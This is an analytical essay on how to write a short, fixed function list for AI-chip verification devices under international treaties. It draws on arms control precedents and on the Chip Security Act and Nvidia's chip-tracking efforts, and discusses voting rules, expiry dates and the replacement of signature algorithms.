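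A device's functions also affect how well the factory has to catch rigged devices. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random one in a thousand finished devices for thorough testing and detailed imaging. The chance of testing at least one rigged device is 0.1 percent if there is only one, 63 percent if there are 1,000, and over 99 percent if there are 5,000. They note that secretly training a large model would require many compromised chips, whereas stealing a powerful model might take only one. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a device that counts computation, but a very poor one for a device that guards a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Adding weight protection to a device that counts computation would require a much better enclosure, even if it took only a few more lines of code.

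### Several methods at once

Baker and colleagues prefer not to depend on any single device. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, checking the results of tests on them, accounting for all the computing at known data centres, and finding hidden data centres. They describe six "layers" of evidence. Three use equipment (features inside the chips, network taps and analog sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies).

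It might seem that six methods would let each device do less. As Baker and colleagues present the layers, however, each could carry out all four tasks by itself if fully built, so the list of functions for each device stays long. What the layers do reduce is how well each one has to perform. If a single method must miss no more than 5 percent of violations, it has to be very good. Three independent methods can each miss 37 percent, because

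0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05

Adding layers also increases the risk to secrets. If each of the three layers had a 2 percent chance of leaking the inspected party's models, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 6 percent. Every extra layer benefits the inspecting party, but the inspected party may reasonably see it as another way to lose its secrets.

The parties could shorten the lists by dividing the work. Part of Baker and colleagues' sensor layer already does this. A power meter in the data centre measures electricity, while a separate, physically secured group of chips repeats samples of the declared work and checks whether the total adds up. The meter has no access to the models, although its readings would still show when the data centre was busy. This moves much of the complexity to a place that both sides can guard, which is easier than securing every server. But the separate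 cluster needs access to code and data, and nobody yet has reliable tests for code designed to fool the repeat run. Dividing the work more narrowly also removes redundancy, since each task then depends on one method.

The layers are harder to make independent than the arithmetic implies. The sensor layer probably needs trusted clusters to analyse its data, and Baker and colleagues also list these clusters among the challenges for network taps. A flaw in the clusters could therefore defeat both the sensors and the taps. Methods that rely on people do not depend on the clusters, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use. How well these programmes would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

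In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, compare many verification methods. They argue that when a technical solution is not ready, greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace it. That could keep the list of functions required of the hardware very short, since inspectors who can count the chips do not need chips that report their own location. But greater access would bring the exposure that states have resisted since the 1950s, and each government would have to decide whether it objects more to inspectors or to sealed monitoring equipment.

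Baker and colleagues also worry about growth. They limit their proposals to very large-scale computing, so small users would not be affected. They would extensively vet and constrain taps and sensors, and would require several parties to approve the use of any verification tool that can also enforce rules.

### Why the list would keep growing

Progress in AI would put pressure on any limit that a treaty set. Suppose states cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every h years. After t years, a run at the cap produces a model that would once have needed

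10²⁶ × 2^(t/h) operations

If h is one year, the cap allows eight times as much after three years, and the parties would have to cut it to an eighth to keep the original standard. A device that counts operations would only need a new limit. But a count of training operations would miss progress from other sources, such as letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers, so the parties would want a new measurement. Baker and colleagues make the general point that even perfect verification of a technical rule does not show that the rule deals with the danger.

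Training across several sites causes a different problem. Large training runs usually need fast connections, so one way to limit the size of a cluster is to restrict how fast its chips can exchange data with chips outside it. As methods improve for training across distant sites with slower connections, a developer could combine ten permitted clusters to train one model. To detect this, the devices would have to recognise one another and pool their records. Petrie and colleagues include authenticated communication between devices for this purpose, which makes each local limiter part of a network.

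A function can also become insufficient while still working perfectly, if people find a new way around the rules. In December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, listed chip smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around American export controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. A location check would not detect this use, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

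The US government responded with a licensing rule based on where customers are headquartered. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, from 19 November 2026, overseas data centres need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Under the scoring in US export rules, that is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, well below the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind. Nvidia has reportedly begun to ask "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent out their computing power, for lists of their customers. A device cannot measure where a customer has its headquarters, so one meant to enforce this rule would need that information from outside, and whoever supplied it would become part of the trusted base.

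Second uses can be the easiest to add because the equipment already exists. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Less than a year later the company was describing it as a way to combat smuggling. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to estimate their locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is function creep much as Koops defined it, and it happened without a treaty. It may also be a sensible use of a tool that many data centres had already installed.

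Petrie and colleagues expect the parts for FlexHEGs to be developed first to protect companies' models and enforce US export controls, with international governance as a later step. This is a realistic view of who will pay for the research. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the drawback that engineers working to commercial deadlines plan for weaker attackers and often tie security features to the rest of a company's own products. States that adopted such a component for a treaty would inherit design decisions made without a hostile government in mind.

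### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a test of these pressures. Its drafts show a list of required functions changing under political pressure, although a domestic export law cannot show how rivals would bargain over a treaty. An early text from the House China Select Committee defined a "chip security mechanism" only as something based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security. According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, the bill introduced in May 2025 would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law and would have let the Commerce Department record each chip's location and end user.

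Later drafts changed both the function and its limits. In August 2025, the House Rules Committee (2025) posted an amendment that allowed a year and called for location verification with technology that was "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. That wording would have worked somewhat like a performance ceiling, because it tied the requirement to what engineers could do on that date. In June 2026, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a version that instead called for "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

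The newer wording states a purpose without specifying a method, which can make the equipment either simpler or more elaborate. Another draft on the House Rules Committee's site counts regular on-site audits as a mechanism, so an exporter might comply by sending someone to count the chips. But if smugglers learned to defeat a location check, it would no longer be "reliable" and officials could ask for something stronger. The bill also provides for assessing and developing additional security mechanisms, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*, so its sponsors expected the list to grow.

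Supporters see the bill as a way to permit more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, argues that without location checks the government must either restrict exports broadly or accept large-scale smuggling. It says timed location checks would protect privacy and not enable surveillance. That is a fair description of a bare timing check, which reveals little beyond distance, but it is less convincing once the government also keeps a permanent record of every chip and its user.

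In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the requirements being feasible, and he said the representatives never put their statement in writing. Even so, a company can't easily argue that location checks are infeasible while requiring customers to use a tool that performs them.

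Nvidia's more serious objection concerned control of the chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a built-in switch for disabling chips would be a permanent weakness that attackers could exploit. He distinguished it from phone-finding software, which the owner chooses to use.

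Reber's distinction between optional software and built-in control is sound engineering, but it became harder to apply in November 2026. Fleet Intelligence is software that customers use to show US Commerce Department auditors where their chips are, and Nvidia's announcement includes no power to disable anything. But the tool is hardly optional for a foreign neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already reported that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will begin.

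Beijing may have had commercial reasons for raising the alarm, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Its question was still reasonable, and a denial could not settle it. Location and disabling functions use many of the same parts, including a secret key, a network port and code that responds to outside messages. A buyer who cannot read the firmware cannot tell which function a chip contains, and even an honest answer about today's firmware would not cover the next update. Unlike the inspected parties in the arms control cases, Chinese buyers had no agreed right to take apart one of every two chips or to insist on a copy of the source code.

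By late 2026 the dispute had moved from what the chips contained to whether China could buy them at all. A House committee had approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. In July, after reports that senators would fold the bill and two others into the annual defence bill, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the damage to global supply chains. His statement, as quoted in Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), does not mention backdoors.

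On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott approved adding all three bills to the defence bill that day, the last approval they needed. The package would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, and would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill by 4 December.

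If it passes, most of the tracked chips will be held legally in third countries by cloud companies that had no part in writing the function list. China would encounter the same technology mainly as a way to keep chips out of China. Aarne and Petrie expect that sufficiently suspicious states may accept only a new design that they helped to make. If a treaty device were developed from Fleet Intelligence, Beijing would have good grounds to insist on such a design.

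## Writing a short function list for AI hardware

Even a jointly designed device would need a text that specifies what it may do. Negotiators could take most of the clauses from earlier treaties.

| Clause | Precedent | Possible rule for AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Article IV of Open Skies, which has no entry for "other sensors" | The device performs the listed functions and no others |
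| Ban on unlisted features | START's rule against equipment able to do unrelated work | The device contains no code, memory or connection that a listed function does not need |
| Performance ceiling | Open Skies' 30-centimetre limit for cameras | Each entry states the finest reading, the highest frequency and the longest storage |
| Right to exclude | START and the 1996 test ban treaty | The inspected party may refuse a device that differs from the approved one |
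| Time to examine | 45 days under the 1990 test ban protocol | No device enters service until the inspected party has studied samples and the full design |
| Separate approval of specifications and models | The OPCW's equipment list | A new model that fits an approved specification needs only an examination |

START had a strict version of the ban on unlisted features. Under its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the host's escorts examined equipment each time inspectors brought it into the country, to confirm that it "cannot perform functions unconnected with the requirements of inspections". They could impound anything that failed. The escorts had to explain their objection, and the inspection team leader could reply. If they still disagreed, both sides recorded their views in a joint document, and the item went into a store that neither could open alone. The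 inspected party could therefore keep the item out of use, but the other side could take the written objection to the consultative commission.

It is easier to establish what a tape measure cannot do than what a computer cannot do, as the ordinary PCs at Votkinsk showed. Negotiators can write a better rule for a purpose-built chip because its makers can hand over the complete design. An examiner can then check which listed function each part serves.

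CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022) gives the inspected state a weaker right than START does. The state can exclude equipment that is unapproved, uncertified or outside the inspection's mandate, but it cannot refuse an approved item merely on suspicion. AI hardware probably needs both rules at different times. Before installation, the inspected party should be able to reject a device on START's terms. Once the devices are running, only the test-ban treaty's narrower right should apply, because START's rule would let a government that planned to cheat stop the monitoring by declaring a device suspicious.

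The test ban treaty also allows some optional equipment. If the inspected state agrees to extra flights over the inspection area, inspectors may bring portable instruments for multispectral imaging, gamma-ray measurement and magnetic mapping. The state's consent admits only those instruments, whereas START's entry for "other equipment as agreed" could admit anything.

Past agreements have allowed little time for examining equipment. START's monitors had to send an inventory at least ten days before a cargo plane landed, according to the United States Department of State's *Procedures for Delivering and Examining Equipment and Supplies Transported by Inspection Airplanes*. Neither ten days nor the test ban protocol's 45 days is likely to be enough for a chip, since researchers still have no settled method for comparing a finished chip with its design file. The period should also start only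 when the inspected party has both the samples and the complete design. Otherwise the inspecting party could use up the time by sending documents late.

Approving specifications separately from models lets equipment be updated without reopening the list. OPCW's *Information for National Authorities of States Parties on Approved Inspection Equipment* (2025) records that members asked in 2010 for an arrangement to help governments get to know the approved equipment, and the OPCW was still running it in 2025. That arrangement lacks a line-by-line account of how each new model meets the approved specification, and the AirTag that appeared under the entry for satellite positioning shows why one is needed. The supplier should have to provide this account, and the inspected party should have it before the model arrives.

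### Hardware that cannot grow

A clause is easier to enforce if the device is physically unable to break it. The simplest way to ensure this is to build the program permanently into the chip's circuits at the factory, with no means of accepting a new version. Examiners compare sample chips with the agreed design. The Trilateral Initiative's plutonium detector also had its software on chips that nobody could rewrite.

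Fixed code can still gain functions if it takes instructions as data. A fixed program that follows a table of rules can do new things when the rules change, which is roughly how a FlexHEG would adapt to new agreements. A short function list should therefore let the parties change only numbers, each within an agreed range.

It is also safer to leave a feature out than to switch it off. START's negotiators learned this from missile launchers. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviets cut up some SS-23 launch vehicles as required and then welded sections back on, according to *START I*, a US legal analysis of the later treaty. START therefore required the parties to cut at least 0.78 metres from the chassis of a road-mobile launcher and banned them from reattaching the pieces. A disabled modem can similarly be switched back on. If the device has no modem, someone would have to install one, and an examiner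 could see it.

The device still needs at least one input, because attestation requires the checker to send it a fresh random number. A hidden switch could be built to respond to one secret value of that number. To prevent either side from choosing that value, the parties can each pick a number and publish a fingerprint of it before either reveals the number. The device then receives a combination of the two numbers.

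If the parties later need another function, they can put it in a separate device with its own power supply and no connection to the first. Examiners then study only the new device, and the original keeps its approval. If the parties disagree about the new device, they can remove it and continue using the original. An analyst can still combine readings from the two devices, so the parties have to consider what the devices reveal together.

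### Amendment or technical change?

Treaties often provide two ways to change their text. An amendment usually needs the same approval as the original treaty. Amendments to New START had to follow the same procedures as the treaty's entry into force, which in the United States include a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But if a change to the treaty's Protocol did "not affect substantive rights or obligations", the two governments could agree on it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a standing committee of officials. START I had used the same test, and it also let its commission agree on additional measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness".

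New START did not specify who would judge whether a change was substantive, so the officials who agreed on a change would also have decided that it was minor enough for them to approve.

The 1996 test ban treaty sets firmer limits on what can change without a formal amendment. Its simplified procedure covers only changes "of an administrative or technical nature" and cannot be used to change the rules for on-site inspections. The Executive Council examines whether a proposal qualifies. If a state rejects the Council's recommendation, the Conference of all the parties decides whether the proposal qualifies and whether to adopt it. A formal amendment needs a majority in favour and no votes against, then ratification by every state that voted for it.

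A treaty on AI hardware should follow this model and put the function list in the part that only an amendment can change. The commission could then deal with connectors, test procedures and spare parts without risk of adding a function.

The commission could also set quantities for a function the treaty already permits. Article IX of New START provided for exchanges of missile telemetry but left the parties to agree on the amount, which they did in the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *On the Amount of Telemetric Information on ICBM and SLBM Launches* (2012). For AI chips, officials might decide each year how many devices to take away for examination.

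### How an addition could pass as a correction

START's commission made many changes. A list published by the United States Government runs to Agreement 55, and at least eight of the titles concern inspection or monitoring equipment. Some changes were trivial. In one agreement of October 1992, which appears with *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the parties replaced one Russian word for "any" with another. The same agreement raised the declared number of undeployed Soviet missiles for mobile launchers from 60 to 66. The parties called all of these changes "corrections", so officials could evidently change a number through the same procedure as a word. The new number may well have been right, since the six extra missiles belonged to a silo-based variant, according to a footnote.

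In 1994 the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Satellite System Receivers* replaced the entries for the navigation receivers used at missile silos. The new entries named a model "with an information input/output port" and also allowed Soviet inspection teams to use an older model, for which they mentioned no port. The port appeared in a list that included batteries and carrying bags. It was probably harmless, because the inspected party supplied the receivers, but a data port on a device belonging to the inspecting party would deserve much more attention. A later version of the annex from the US State Department lists only a "Portable receiver", with no limit on the model or its ports.

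Another change let inspectors use existing equipment on a new occasion. Agreement 25 concerned radiation detectors at exhibitions of long-range cruise missiles without nuclear warheads. According to a footnote in the US State Department's text, the agreement extended one of the equipment lists to those exhibitions. The detectors probably still served the same purpose, which was to show that an object was not nuclear.

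The parties agreed to these changes, and none of them looks abusive. But the standard reason for them could justify much more. Both the 1994 agreement and the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Changes to Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* begin by stating that they improve "viability and effectiveness", which almost any upgrade does.

Suppose an AI treaty permits a usage counter that reports one total per chip every quarter. The inspecting party first proposes adding the time to each report, so that engineers can tell when a faulty counter stopped. A year later it asks for hourly totals, to help them locate faults more precisely. It then asks for two years of storage, in case a network failure interrupts the reports. Each proposal would make the equipment more reliable, and the function list would still have one entry, "usage counter". Together they would increase the readings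 from four a year to 8,760, enough to show when a developer trained a model and roughly how long it took.

Defining "substantive" could prevent this. A change would count as substantive if it let the device release a new kind of reading, release an existing one in more detail or more often, keep readings longer, send them to someone new, accept a new input or act on the chip. The parties would compare each proposal with the list they signed, not with the latest version, so that small changes could not add up unnoticed. Any change that a party called substantive would need an amendment.

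That last rule would let a government obstruct genuine corrections, but most of those can wait. The commission should also publish every change to the equipment, because a legislature cannot object to a new function it has not heard about. By contrast, START's third agreement, on corrections to coordinates, is confidential.

### An illustrative list with four functions

The following example is invented, including its numbers. Two states agree to register their large AI chips and to keep the total computation at each declared data centre below a quarterly limit. Each may visit the other's data centres. A small device attached to each chip has this function list:

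> 1. Identity: the device creates and keeps one secret key, which it uses only to sign the statements below.
> 2. Attestation: on receiving a 32-byte random number, the device signs it together with a fingerprint of its own code and settings.
> 3. Usage counter: on request, the device reports how many operations the chip has performed since installation, rounded down to a multiple of 10²⁰.
> 4. Tamper evidence: the device reports whether anyone has opened its enclosure.
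>
> The device performs no other function. The inspected party relays requests for the usage count, and need not relay more than one every 90 days.

The device has no clock, which would have been a fifth function. The inspected party controls the path requests take to the device, so it can enforce the 90-day interval without trusting the device. If the inspected party refuses to pass on a request that is due, the inspecting party will notice.

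The rounding is a performance ceiling. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second takes about 28 hours to perform 10²⁰, so inspectors cannot work out the details of a short job from the total. The chip can perform about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in a full quarter, which makes the rounding error at most 1.3 percent. If the counter restarted at zero each quarter, an operator could hide nearly 10²⁰ operations every quarter by stopping just below the next multiple. The running total prevents this because any operations left out of one report count towards the next.

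Suppose that officials then propose three additions.

| Question | Location | Remote disabling | Workload classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a treaty duty need it? | No, unless chips must stay at declared sites | No, because it punishes violations but does not detect them | No, while the limit covers all computation |
| Could the verifier do it elsewhere? | Yes, by counting chips during visits | Partly: inspectors could watch the host cut the power | Partly: a guarded cluster could repeat samples of the work |
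| What would it reveal? | Where the chips are, including military sites | Almost nothing | What the owner is working on |
| What code would it add? | Timed replies over a network | Code to receive and check commands | A classifier, with updates as training methods change |
| Who else could use it? | Export control officials and military planners | Anyone who stole the command key | Competitors and intelligence agencies |

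Remote disabling is the easiest of these to refuse. Its supporters could fairly reply that a quarterly total might reveal a violation three months late, after the forbidden model was finished. More frequent totals would shorten the delay without letting a foreign government shut down the chips. They would also reveal more about the owner's schedule, so the parties should negotiate them as a change in performance.

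Location data would become useful if the states later agreed to keep chips at declared sites. One timing device per building would then be much easier to examine than a location function in every chip. The device would show only where the building was, so inspectors would still have to check that the registered chips were inside.

Workload classification is a harder case. Companies would dislike a limit that counted the work of serving customers as well as training, so governments might prefer to limit only training. A device can check a limit on all operations by counting them, but to check a limit on training it must also identify which operations are training. The wording of the treaty's limit therefore largely determines how long the function list is.

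That judgement will sometimes be wrong. If a classifier gets 1 percent of quarterly reports wrong, 10,000 chips will produce about 100 wrong reports each quarter, and inspectors may want more access to resolve each one. If the states insist on a training limit, they should have the guarded cluster do the classification instead of the chip's device.

Accepting all three additions would raise the number of functions from four to seven. The number of pairs to examine is

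n(n − 1)/2

which rises from 6 to 21. Twelve of the 15 additional pairs combine an old function with a new one. The other three combine two new functions and are the most worrying. With location and disabling, someone could switch off every chip in one region. Classification and disabling would make it possible to stop one kind of work, and location and classification would produce a map of the sites where a country trains its models. If the parties put the three additions in a second device with its own identity key, each device would have four functions and six pairs, so examiners would have 12 pairs to study instead of 21.

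### What different voting rules would let through

If N parties must all approve a change, and each independently does so with probability p, the chance of approval is

pᴺ

With p at 0.9, a proposal succeeds 81 percent of the time with two parties and 59 percent with five, the number in START after the Soviet Union broke up. With the 34 parties of Open Skies, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If a two-thirds vote were enough, the same proposal would almost always pass among 34 parties.

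States do not decide independently, however. Allies consult one another, and if the 34 voted as two blocs, the chance of unanimity would return to 81 percent. Sponsors also rewrite a proposal until its opponents can accept it. But an unrelated dispute can block every proposal at once, as the quarrel over Cyprus did in Open Skies. Approvals and failures therefore tend to cluster.

The chance of unanimous approval also depends on the proposal. If each party has a 99 percent chance of approving an urgent repair, 34 parties will all approve it 71 percent of the time. If each has a 50 percent chance of approving an intrusive new function, even two parties will both approve it only 25 percent of the time. Unanimity therefore keeps out most additions, but it becomes a serious obstacle to repairs as membership grows. Under a two-thirds rule, repairs would pass easily, but an outvoted state might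 have to accept a new function in its own data centres. A treaty with many parties should require unanimity for additions and use an easier rule for repairs.

START's commission had a partial solution, set out in *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*. A party that sent no diplomatic note about an agreement counted as consenting, unless a signatory had exempted that agreement from the rule. A party that objected had 30 days to explain why, and it had to attend the next session unless the parties resolved the matter first. Every party could still block a change, but not by ignoring it. This rule would suit repairs but would be dangerous for new functions, because a small ministry might miss the notice.

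### Replacing a weakened signature algorithm

A frozen list would be hard to maintain if someone found a flaw in the mathematics behind the device's signatures. For example, an American company might find such a flaw, tell its own government and keep the details secret so that attackers could not use them.

The device in the example signs everything it reports. If the inspected party learned to forge the signatures, it could report any total, and if the inspecting party learned to, it could fabricate a violation. With unchangeable code, no update could fix the devices. The CORRTEX protocol let the parties safely keep using the approved equipment while they argued, but that would not be safe here because the approved equipment's signatures could be forged.

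Secrecy makes agreement harder. The United States would have to ask China to replace the algorithm in, say, 100,000 devices because of a flaw that the company would not describe. Chinese officials could not easily tell an honest warning from an attempt to install an algorithm that the United States could break. A full explanation might convince them, but it would also show them how to attack every other system that used the old algorithm.

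The parties can avoid much of this by building two signature algorithms, based on different mathematics, into the device from the start. Each side could choose one. The device would sign every report with both, and the checker would accept a report only if both signatures were valid. If one algorithm failed, a forger would still have to break the other, and nobody would have to disclose a secret or win a vote.

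This arrangement has drawbacks. Examiners would have a second algorithm to study, and the reports would be longer. Signatures under the main post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are thousands of bytes long, compared with 64 for a widely used older type. A rigged device could use the extra space to leak data. The function list should therefore require signatures without any random element, so that the inspected party can have the device sign the same statement twice and check that the results match. That test would catch simple leaks, but a clever designer might get around it.

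If both algorithms became weak, the parties would have to replace the signing part by hand. They would approve a new module with the same connections and swap it into each device. Replacing the modules in 100,000 devices at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four weeks for 50 technicians.

The old module could authenticate the new one by signing its key, provided the swap happens before anyone can forge the old signatures. After that, a forger could use the same step to register a fake, so inspectors would have to watch the swap. A forger could also backdate false reports, so both parties should store each quarterly total when it arrives to have a shared record for comparison.

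Such a swap is a replacement, which the treaty should make easier than an addition. START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* offers a starting point. It let the two sides agree directly on new equipment with a similar purpose and characteristics. If they could not agree, or the equipment differed, the matter went to the commission. A stricter test for an AI device could count a change as a replacement only if the old part is removed and the inspecting party can learn and do exactly what it could before.

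A new signing module passes this test if it signs the same statements for the same people. It fails if it also accepts remote updates, even if they are meant to make the next replacement easier. Engineers would have good reasons to ask for remote updates, particularly after four weeks of swapping modules by hand, but the emergency would leave the parties little time to examine the request. The parties should approve the module without the update function and consider that function separately.

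The two sides might still disagree about the module itself. In the meantime, they could rely on power meters and more frequent visits instead of the device's reports. That would be less precise and more intrusive, so both sides would have some reason to settle the disagreement.

### Expiry dates and one-in-one-out rules

When every party has a veto, functions are hard to add and also hard to remove, because a party that regrets accepting one needs the others' consent to drop it. If a function has an expiry date, it ends unless every party agrees to keep it. New START applied this idea to a whole treaty, with a ten-year term and an extension of no more than five years.

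For AI hardware, each added function could expire after three years unless both parties renew it. Useful functions might then lapse too. If each party approves a renewal with probability 0.9, an added function survives three renewals only about 53 percent of the time. The four original functions should therefore last as long as the treaty, with regular reviews. The test ban treaty has no end date but provides for a review conference after ten years, which must take account of new scientific and technological developments.

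A function must actually stop when it expires. Code with an end date needs a trustworthy clock, which the example device does not have. If the added function is in a separate device, the inspected party can unplug it while inspectors watch.

A one-in-one-out rule would admit a new function only if it replaced an old one. The list would stay at four entries and six pairs, but each swap would create three new pairs to examine. The rule is weak because functions are not equal. A government could offer to give up tamper evidence in return for remote disabling. It could also merge two entries to make room for another, since a single entry can be as broad as the OPCW's sampling kit, which contains dozens of tools.

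A limit on size would be harder to evade. The program in the Apple IIe warhead detector took up about 4,000 bytes. The parties could set a limit for an AI device, probably higher than that because of the signature code, and also limit the number of connections and the length of each report. Engineers who wanted to add something would then have to simplify something else.

### If AI changes faster than the list

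Although AI develops quickly, some of the changes would affect only the numbers in the treaty, not the list of functions. If more efficient methods forced the parties to lower their limit, the usage counter could check the new limit without modification. The counter would also cover models that calculate for longer before they answer, because it counts all operations.

Other changes would require a new measurement. Flexible hardware could start making it sooner because nobody would have to build and install another device. But the parties would still have to agree on the new function and examine it, which can take years, as it did for digital cameras under Open Skies.

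The parties could also introduce a separate device with new chips. If owners replace their chips steadily over five years, half would have the device after two and a half years. Inspectors and guarded clusters would have to cover the rest in the meantime.

That delay could be too long. Suppose researchers found that a model's danger depended mainly on how its developers trained it and hardly at all on how much computation they used. A counter would then be nearly useless, while programmable processors already attached to the chips might begin running the right tests within months. Governments that expect such a discovery soon have good reason to consider flexible hardware, even though its trusted base is larger and they would have to examine every update.
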